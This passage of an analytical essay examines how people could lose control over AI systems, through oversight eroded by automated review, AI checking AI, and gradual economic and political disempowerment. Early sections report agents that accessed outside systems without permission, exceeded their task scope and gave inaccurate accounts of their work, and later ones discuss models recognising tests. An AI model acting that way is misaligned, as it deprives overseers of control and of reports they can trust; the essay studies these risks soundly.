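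Each step is open to doubt. One of the paper's referees suggested that a system cannot really have goals unless something matters to it, which might require a body and a place in society. Bales gives this objection some weight but does not think it decisive, because later systems might meet the requirement or be dangerous without meeting it. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

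By 2026 there was good evidence that AI agents did not always stay within the limits people set for them. During tests and training, OpenAI's agents accessed outside computer systems without permission. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several cases, including ones involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing websites.

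On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back, and in some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

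A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that anyone is at the mercy of an AI system, because exceeding its scope does not show that a system has a stable aim of its own. A builder who climbs into the neighbour's garden to finish a fence is trespassing, but he only wants to finish the fence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* gives this reading some support. The model had become better at finishing difficult jobs instead of giving up early, and Jain said that it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to complete their assignment. On this view, the systems were too persistent at their owners' tasks, which is a serious fault but not the same as pursuing aims of their own.

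Exploiting someone's dependence also takes more than a willingness to break rules. To bargain, a system would have to recognise that its owner could not easily leave, make a demand, and convince the owner that refusing would be worse than agreeing. Its aims would also have to stay the same over time, or the owner would gain nothing by agreeing. The published accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra do not describe anything like this.

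OpenAI's ability to say no is only slightly reassuring, because the conditions were easy. The company had not yet released the model and already had other GPT-6 models to sell, so saying no meant only a delayed launch and some wasted effort. It could also redirect the underlying model, which it plans to investigate, retrain and use in later versions. A haulage company that had relied on such a model for ten years would find the same decision far more expensive. People also have some power over AI systems for as long as the systems depend on them, though that may change.

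The sceptic's reply is strongest against the idea of an AI system that makes threats. It is weaker against one that quietly diverts resources, because diversion requires no bargaining. A system pursuing punctual deliveries could keep buying unapproved computing power without any information about how much it would cost its owner to stop using it. It would have an aim of its own in the only sense that affects the company's finances, and it might have picked up that aim from a carelessly worded instruction.

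For that reason, the system's inaccurate reports may be more worrying than its overstepping. In the haulage example, the option of replacing the system for $50 million limits the company's losses to $5 million a year, because the company will switch if it loses more. If the company relies only on the system's own reports, it may never find out that it should switch.

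## When judging and correcting the work are automated too

Even a system with no aims of its own can leave its owner unaware of problems. If it both does the work and reports on it, people may take as long to discover an accidental error as they would to discover a theft.

To redirect a system, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to change and make the change. After the Flash Crash, regulators investigated, chose new limits and later saw how well those limits worked. AI systems could take over each of these jobs. The people nominally in charge would then keep their legal powers but might no longer know how to use them.

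### The control loop and requisite variety

Chin and colleagues base their account of control on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. A thermostat shows why their control loop has to repeat. After turning the heating on, it measures the room's temperature again, and only that second measurement shows what effect the heating had. A thermostat that checked only whether it had sent a signal to the boiler could not detect that the boiler was broken.

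Sensing, deciding and acting can each fail while the other two work. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans routes with data from its timetable app, and so cuts services that elderly people without the app rely on. The company can decide and act well, but its sensing fails because the app data leaves out these passengers.

A controller also needs enough different responses to meet the problems it faces. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of *requisite variety* in 1956. Suppose an official may face six kinds of mistake and has three remedies, each of which fixes only one kind. Three kinds of mistake will remain, however clever she is. Ashby's general rule is that if the same response never has the same result for two different problems, the number of possible results is at least the number of problems divided by the number of responses. Here that minimum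 is 6 ÷ 3 = 2, so the official cannot always get the one result she wants.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a controller could do (its "intrinsic variety") from what it will do (its "effective variety"). A heater powerful enough for a blizzard still won't keep the room warm in one if someone has set it never to run at full power. Speed matters too, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless.

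### One payment in two benefits agencies

A hypothetical agency uses software to calculate and pay a monthly benefit to people on low incomes. One claimant is a cleaner whose hours change from month to month. She earned little in March and should receive £400, but the software spreads her yearly earnings evenly over twelve months and pays her £280. One claim in a hundred has the same fault.

In the first version of the agency, software calculates the payments and officials audit them. Each month they draw 500 files at random and work out the payments themselves. The fault affects 1 per cent of files, so a sample contains five faulty files on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.7 per cent. An official finds the cleaner's file or one like it. Her manager decides that earnings should count in the month people receive them, and programmers change the software. The next sample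 still contains two faulty payments, both to people with two jobs, so the programmers try again.

In the second version, AI also selects the audits, writes the reports and drafts the rules. It picks the files it rates most likely to contain mistakes, which may well find more mistakes than a random draw would. But it treats its own method of averaging earnings as correct, so it rates the cleaner's file as low risk. Officials could audit 5,000 files chosen this way without finding a case like hers.

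Then a newspaper prints the cleaner's story, and the director orders the same change as in the first version. The AI system drafts a rule for people with "irregular earnings", which it defines as pay that varies by more than half from month to month. The cleaner's pay varies by about a third, so the rule doesn't cover the cleaner. The system applies the rule, selects some files and reports that 99 per cent of them comply. The report is accurate because it measures compliance with the rule as drafted, but the cleaner still gets £280.

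| Step | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | Officials check random files | AI chooses the files and summarises the findings |
| Deciding what to change | Officials write the new rule | Officials approve a rule that AI drafted |
| Making the change | Programmers alter the software | AI alters the software |
| Seeing whether it worked | Officials check random files again | AI reports on its own compliance |

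The director can still give orders, and the system still acts on them, but she can no longer tell whether it has carried them out. She lost that ability when the agency gave up its last regular source of information that did not pass through the system. Letting AI draft the rules did not by itself cause this, because officials with their own random sample would have come across people like the cleaner and seen that the draft was too narrow.

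By Butler's test, the director has lost no control, because the agency could return to the first version next month. But she has no reason to think it should. Losing control of a system and being unable to give it up are therefore separate problems, and either can occur without the other.

Complaints also provide information, but they are unreliable. A cleaner who receives too little may assume that the agency is right, and officials may ignore the complaints they get. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's yearly income much as the imaginary software does, and demanded money back from many who owed nothing. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that the government could not establish debts this way, but the scheme continued for more than two years. Human officials ran it and had the evidence, so keeping people in charge of the checks does not guarantee that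 they will act.

The director also has fewer possible responses. Formally, she can rewrite any rule, replace the system or stop it, but nobody on her staff knows the rules well enough to rewrite them, and stopping the system would leave claimants without money. In practice she can only approve or reject what the system drafts, which is very little variety for an agency with thousands of kinds of claim.

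One could reply that directors have never checked individual payments. Chin and colleagues compare this kind of control to that of a shepherd, who can move a flock with a dog's help without directing each sheep. The comparison is fair and suggests that an agency can safely delegate a great deal, but a shepherd can see for himself where the flock has gone. The director could also see the results if she restored the random audits, which would occupy about four full-time officials at an hour a file.

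### Human review when output doubles

Software companies provide unusually good evidence on what happens to human checking, because their tools record who reviewed each change. A programmer normally submits a proposed change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the team merges it into the main code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. Their records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By comparing developers with one another in the same month, the researchers estimated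 the gain from using AI at 1.46 times. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An automated tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| The team merged it | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. For every 100 pull requests it had produced before, it now produced about 310. People reviewed roughly 211 of these, more than twice as many as before, but about 99 had no human review, compared with 11 at the start.

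Reviewers seem to have been about as careful with AI's work as with other work. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20 per cent longer to merge after that review. But the reviewers had too much to read. In Ashby's terms, problems arrived faster than reviewers could respond, so they approved more changes without comment and left others to the automated tools.

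He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise either. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a merge shows only that a change got through review, which means less once review has become lenient or automatic, and developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault. As He and colleagues acknowledge, neither measure captures hidden defects, serious incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The measures also don't show how many people still understand the code well enough to redirect it. The company was unusually keen on AI, so others may not have gone as far in adopting it.

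Findings from other projects are mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although people may have read some of them without leaving a trace. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, found that the typical project merged almost no pull requests without review, and that the unreviewed share of agents' work was falling.

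These findings can all be true. *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so a few huge projects cannot dominate the result. Some projects may merge a lot of unread code while most still read nearly everything. Where projects skipped reviews, they did so for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they were choosing what to review.

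The number of comments is harder to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from people, and took this as a sign that reviewers were paying attention. But agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments counted in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, counted only human comments and found that the number per thousand lines of code had fallen. It also fell for code with no trace of AI, so reviewers may be paying less attention to all code.

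### What Anthropic reports about itself

AI companies have gone further than most in automating their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

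Claude also checks much of this work. One copy of Claude reviews proposed code changes before they are merged, and another judges whether a coding session succeeded. By that measure, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Some of that improvement is surely real, but the figure would also rise if the judging became more lenient.

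Claude has led some research too. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Attempts were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents designed all the experiments. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

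None of this shows whether Anthropic's staff could still find and correct a serious mistake in Claude's work. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is only one person's account, but neither the share of code nor the success rate would show whether many others felt the same.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI much as they have kept control of other machines. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their forecast describes the median outcome and excludes military AI.

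Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that greater capability does not automatically bring power. They think people can therefore limit what a system may do without first guaranteeing what its goals are. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They accept that this has happened in chess, where speed matters, but believe such cases are rare. Where machines must act faster than people can, as in parts of a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people control the plant as a whole.

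They have little faith in making a person approve every decision. That would waste most of the benefit of automation, so the person would turn into a rubber stamp or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted suggest that they are right about the rubber stamp. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterwards;
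- monitoring that alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly;
- fail-safes that put a faulty system into a safe state, and circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges;
- "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires.

They expect this supervision to become a large part of human work. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, whereas factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring and programming machines. Office workers could similarly shift to supervising AI. They would also have to specify exactly what they wanted from it, which anyone who has commissioned software knows is hard.

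Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces will drive most of this, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation should do the rest. They cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which was less cautious than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its predictions relied on whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics.

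Their methods would work well in the benefits agency. Least privilege alone would bar the system that pays claimants from choosing the payments that officials audit. The disagreement is over whether organisations will stop at the first version. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that letting AI handle whole tasks will be an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the risks to discourage it.

Risks discourage an organisation only if it notices them and bears the consequences. Everyone could see when a Cruise car had an accident. The benefits agency has no competitors, its claimants can't go elsewhere, and each underpayment saves it money. Regulators would have to provide nearly all the deterrence, and they would need a source of information about payments outside the agency's own system.

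Critics of the essay dispute its comparison with earlier technologies, arguing that AI can make decisions, while electricity helped people carry out their own. They also point out that teams of a person and a computer once beat the best chess computers, until the computers improved so much that the person had nothing to add. If the same happened in auditing, supervisors would keep their jobs but contribute nothing. AI has also far surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, a task without time pressure, so the critics deny that chess is a special case because of its speed.

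Another objection is that competition may reward carelessness. A company that believes it is in a race will accept some errors to move faster, and if the system is powerful, one error could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that garment makers, mines and airlines once competed in the same way, and that regulation ended those races by making companies pay for poor safety. That worked partly because society as a whole could survive the accidents, which the critics doubt is true of AI.

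The claim of slow adoption now looks like the weakest part of the essay, at least outside dangerous work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI went in about a year from writing almost no pull requests to writing most of them, and automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. The company had not first worked out how much human review it needed. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for the depth of review and decide in advance which changes can be merged without a person reading them. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably agree, but a firm can easily postpone such decisions while its output is doubling.

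### AI systems that check other AI systems

If people can't read everything, other AI systems could read it for them. Narayanan and Kapoor support using AI judges to assess proposed actions and simple, reliable systems to oversee more capable ones. Anthropic's weak-supervisor project suggests that this kind of oversight is promising but not ready to rely on.

How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose the benefits agency makes 1,000 wrong payments a month and its checker catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 100. A second checker that was equally good and independent would catch 90 of those and leave 10. If it used the same model and missed the same payments, it would leave all 100. If 50 of the 100 were of a kind that neither checker could detect, the second would catch 45 of the other 50 and leave 55.

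Anthropic found that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so an AI checker can catch some mistakes that human review doesn't. But Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes in its engineers' code, so the test is only weak evidence of how well Claude would catch its own mistakes.

Officials can test a checker without understanding how it works. They could slip 50 wrong payments into the files each month, keep the list to themselves and count how many the checker reported. If it found 45, they would have a rough idea of how much it missed elsewhere. The test covers only the kinds of mistake officials think of, and a capable system might recognise the planted files and check them more carefully. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's safety policy treats a model's awareness of being tested as something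 that could weaken oversight.

An agency with a good checker depends on two systems instead of one. If the supplier withdrew the checker, the payments would continue but hardly anyone would examine them. Despite this added dependence, officials can have more control, because they learn of mistakes they would never have found themselves. They keep that advantage as long as they can test the checker, replace it and act on what it reports.

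Even a perfectly independent checker would not have helped the cleaner if it applied the rule the first system drafted. Her pay varied by only a third, so both systems would have treated £280 as correct. To find the fault, an official would have had to compare some payments with the director's original order, as the officials in the first version did every month.

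## When institutions no longer need people's work

A government that lets AI run its benefits agency still needs workers elsewhere to earn the wages it taxes. If AI systems did nearly all the work in the economy, the government would no longer need those workers. They would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and neither audits nor an off switch could restore it.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term *gradual disempowerment* for the loss of human influence as people are replaced step by step in the economy, the state and culture. People have some explicit control, through voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because an economy or army that depends on people has to keep them fairly healthy and willing to cooperate, even if nobody in charge cares about them. The paper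 argues that AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any AI system seizing power.

### What people supply, and what happens if they stop

Workers can withhold their labour by striking or by taking another job, so a firm that treats its staff badly risks losing their labour. That pressure disappears if AI does the work. People could still influence firms as customers, but most people's spending money comes from their wages. Without wages, they would have only what they own, which for many people is very little.

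A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight for it. In the United States, income and payroll taxes bring in about four-fifths of federal revenue. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to carry out the new government's instructions, and the new government collapsed within a week. An AI civil service would not join a strike, although its designers might build it to refuse illegal orders. Citizens would still have the vote, but a government that ignored an election result would have less to fear.

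Culture depends on people to create songs, stories and political ideas and pass them on. An idea spreads only if people choose to repeat it, and one that harms them too badly runs out of believers. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have a handful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which rejects much of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, accepts that culture has always had to keep people alive and productive, and that this limit would disappear once nobody needed their labour. AI systems that wrote for one another could then spread a creed that was bad for people. People would still have some influence as an audience, since they could refuse to read or watch what AI produced.

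People may lose some of this influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will at first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects values that people working alone would not have expressed, important work will drift away from what people want before anyone loses their job.

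### Why losing one kind of influence weakens the others

People who lose influence in one area can often use their influence in another to get it back. Workers who lose their jobs to a machine can vote for a party that promises to help them. People without the vote can strike, as Belgian workers did in 1893. Their general strike won the vote for nearly all adult men, though richer men got extra votes.

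Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could weaken all of these remedies at once, because money affects politics and culture, and culture affects how people vote and spend. Imagine a country where AI companies pay most of the taxes. Unemployed workers want the companies to pay more, but they cannot strike without jobs, and ministers fear that the companies will move abroad. The companies' systems also write most of the news, so voters often hear about the dangers of higher taxes.

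David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, expects competition between countries to make this worse. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025, he predicted that politicians would promise to protect jobs but find no workable way to do it. People would then live on payments from the state and spend their time campaigning for bigger ones. Governments can tolerate protests today because most protesters have to go back to work. Duvenaud thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population were free to block roads all day, governments would have to restrict their freedom or collapse.

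Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, since people who can bring down a state still have power. Duvenaud replied that their ability to cause trouble would provoke the crackdown. They would also have lost milder forms of pressure, such as strikes. A train driver can stop work for a day and return when the employer makes an offer, but someone without a job can only obstruct other people.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a crackdown. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their votes and formal authority while the real decisions move to automated processes. Institutions start to treat human judgement as an expensive delay and bypass it. People then get less practice at judging, so bypassing them seems more sensible the next time. This is an argument about incentives, not a finding about any existing government,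 but it explains how the loss of competence that Kaczynski described could reinforce itself.

### Why electrification was different

Electricity also took over a great deal of work. Electric light put lamplighters out of a job, and household appliances later did much of what servants had done. But employers still needed people. The economic historian Warren Devine estimated that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Factories employed far more workers in 1929 than in 1899.

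The American government also came to need its citizens more. About 4 million Americans paid federal income tax in 1939. By 1945, more than 40 million did, and about 12 million were serving in the armed forces.

The grid even gave some workers new power. In the winter of 1973–74, a dispute with Britain's coal miners left power stations so short of fuel that the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The government called an election over the dispute and lost. Because the country needed electricity and could not generate enough without the miners, its dependence on the grid strengthened one group of citizens against the government.

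### When only one side needs the other

Butler thought machines depend on people as much as people depend on machines. If he was right, people have little to fear, because two parties can depend on each other forever and both keep their influence.

Suppose an island's residents cannot live without its only ferry company, and the company has no other passengers. Neither side can leave, perhaps for a century, but the islanders have a say in the timetable because the company would go bankrupt if they stopped buying tickets. Emerson would have said that each side has power over the other because the other depends on it.

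Then a mine opens on the island and pays the company to carry its ore. The islanders need the ferry as much as before, and leaving is no harder. But the company could now cancel every passenger sailing and still make a profit, so the islanders have lost most of their influence over it. Someone who checked only whether the islanders could go back to rowing would miss this loss.

Self-sufficiency offers only partial protection. A family that grows its own food and generates its own power hardly depends on the state, but the state could still seize its land or fail to stop a neighbour from seizing it. If the state doesn't need the family as taxpayers or soldiers, it loses little by treating them badly. So people can lose influence this way even if they never depend on AI themselves.

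However, being needed is not enough to give people influence. They must also be able to refuse to work, preferably together. Slave owners needed slaves and medieval lords needed serfs, but slaves and serfs had little say because their masters could punish them for refusing. This counts against the simplest version of Duvenaud's view, which is that Western states have treated people well because they needed them. He adds that industrial countries needed people who were educated and free to move about, and that such people are harder to coerce. But he still sums up the argument by saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", which greatly understates how bad slavery was.

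### States that live on oil

No state runs on AI yet, but oil has let some governments manage with very little tax from their citizens. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the likely result as "no taxation, no representation". Oil comes from a few places and needs large investments, so a government can easily control the income. Rulers who do not need their citizens' money can then ignore their demands. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

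Haber and Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Most earlier studies had compared different countries over fairly short periods, but Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil. The cause could also run the other way, if bad government drives out other industries and leaves a country with only oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that oil held back democracy.

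Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil clearly made a move to democracy less likely from about 1980. They attributed the change to governments in developing countries, which took over their oil industries in the 1970s and began to keep the profits. Ranjit Lall filled gaps in the data statistically and also found the effect only after the takeovers. This fits the mechanism well, because oil should free a ruler from taxpayers only once the ruler gets the money.

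If that is right, rulers should have to share power again when the oil runs down. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production had fallen for at least ten years, and found that 33 had become more democratic ten years after the peak. Many other countries also became more democratic in those decades, so it is more informative to compare the oil countries with the general trend. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and the larger producers' scores had risen by about 20. People can therefore regain influence when rulers need them again, but income from AI might never run out the way oil does.

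Oil states understate the risk of automation in one respect, because they still need workers. Strikes had stopped Iran's oil exports by the end of 1978, and the shah fled the country in January 1979. An oilfield run by AI could have kept pumping through the strikes. But the research on oil states is mainly about how long dictatorships last. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The oil evidence is therefore more worrying for countries whose citizens already have little power than for established democracies.

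The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that taxes matter so much. Many Americans pay no federal income tax and can still vote. He thinks ordinary people's influence comes from what they could do if the government ignored them, including rebelling, striking and not being there to do the work. If he is right, oil money removes only a minor source of people's influence, and AI could remove a much larger one.

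### Aristocrats and kings

Duvenaud's historical examples are people who owned a great deal and lost power anyway. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, but they missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings went from having absolute power to being figureheads. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

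*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* explains how landowning aristocrats could fall behind. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, so landowners needed to move their money into industry. But they could not buy a share of every growing business, because nobody knew which ones would succeed. Many industrialists also started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never needed the aristocrats' money. Investors who want a share of every new technology company face the same problems today.

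Some readers of the essay thought its main example contradicted its argument, since the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this describes only the families that survived. Many French and Russian nobles lost their estates, and some lost their lives. In Britain the process was gentler and much slower. The House of Lords lost its veto over taxation in 1911, and most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999, but some of the families still have their land.

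Kings illustrate one-sided dependence better than landowners do. English kings needed money for wars, and Parliament would grant it only in return for concessions. Over time Parliament and its ministers learned to govern without the king, while he still needed them to pay for his household. People who nominally owned an economy that AI systems ran without their help would be in much the same position as the king.

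But ministers and industrialists had ambitions of their own. One reader pointed out that if AI systems reliably served their owners, those owners would be like aristocrats whose factory managers and workers were all devoted to making them richer. It is hard to see how such aristocrats could have lost. Duvenaud's examples are therefore much more worrying if AI systems, or the people who run them, have aims of their own.

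### Whether votes, property and law could hold

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still have an income without wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60. AI then raises production to 1,000, and wages fall to zero. A 6 per cent tax on production would replace all the lost wages and still leave the owners far richer than before. But workers earned their 60 because employers needed them, whereas they would receive the tax money only as long as those in power chose to collect it and hand it over. Pettit would call the workers dominated unless they could force the government to keep paying.

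Voting might be enough to make governments look after people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, and democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because so many of them vote. But other voters, whose work the government does need, also support this spending because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet been in a situation where almost nobody's work is needed, so it isn't known whether votes alone would be enough.

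Property owners also need someone to enforce their rights. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) draws on Jeffrey Winters's argument that the very rich in democracies no longer protect their own property and instead rely on the state to protect it. Property therefore cannot protect people from a state that no longer needs them, although the state might keep respecting property rights out of habit or to encourage investment.

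Some people expect AI to make today's inequality permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes a forecast in which AI does even the work of entrepreneurs, so nobody can get rich by starting a business. Everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. This contradicts the account of the aristocrats, who fell behind because their investments grew more slowly than other people's, but in both accounts people who own nothing do badly.

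Duvenaud admits that property rights might survive and calls this "one of the fuzzier parts" of his story. He expects a long, comfortable period in which almost everything gets cheaper. He thinks the danger comes later, when land or energy runs short and using an acre to support a few people seems wasteful compared with using it to run millions of digital minds. He still estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, which seems very confident for an argument with such an uncertain step.

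*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects a small elite to keep power. Its rough guess, made after a couple of days' reading, is that everybody losing power while AI does as its developers intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. Most people would lose their influence whether or not an elite kept its own, so the difference might not matter much to them. Sienicki and Sienicki rate human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledge that a single number doesn't show how that influence is divided among people.

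### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that citizens could defend themselves by each having an AI system to represent their political interests. The system might read each bill and warn them about clauses that would hurt them. The paper also predicts that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have systems good enough to organise an effective protest, and thinks governments would keep the most capable ones for themselves.

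The same post describes how its optimistic view could turn out to be wrong. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete for customers, who come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still want the truth and can buy AI that provides it, but they launch fewer companies and become a shrinking minority. Most people no longer want to respond, so nobody has to prevent them from doing so.

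Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios make people too passive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the changes reinforce each other and hardly anything counteracts them, yet people have often organised against technology that threatened them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also thinks the European Union may cope with job losses better than the United States because it has stronger workers' rights and social security. He even thinks that expectations of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

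This criticism is fair, and it makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But the machine-breakers lost. Jedlička mentions a more successful case, Hollywood's screenwriters, who struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios could not yet manage without them. The same strike would achieve very little against a studio that had already replaced its writers, so people who want to resist have good reason to do it early.

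Some people believe that ordinary people's political influence began to decline long before AI. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what the public wanted with what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups. Other researchers replied that average and rich Americans agreed about nine times out of ten, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway.

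If Gilens and Page are right, Americans had little influence over policy even while employers and the government needed their work. They could still have threatened to stop working, but they rarely did so on a large scale. AI would take away a power that most people seldom use, so they might not notice the loss until they needed it.

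## Whether reliance on AI can still be undone

People who hand a task to AI may not notice that they are getting worse at it until they have to do it themselves. An organisation can go back to manual work only if its staff still have enough of the skill, or can relearn it before the harm becomes too great. Medicine provides some of the best evidence on this, because clinics record what doctors find with and without AI.

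### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations without AI.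 In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations without AI.

That is a fall of about a fifth, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. But the clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left them free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study did not record how long they took. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

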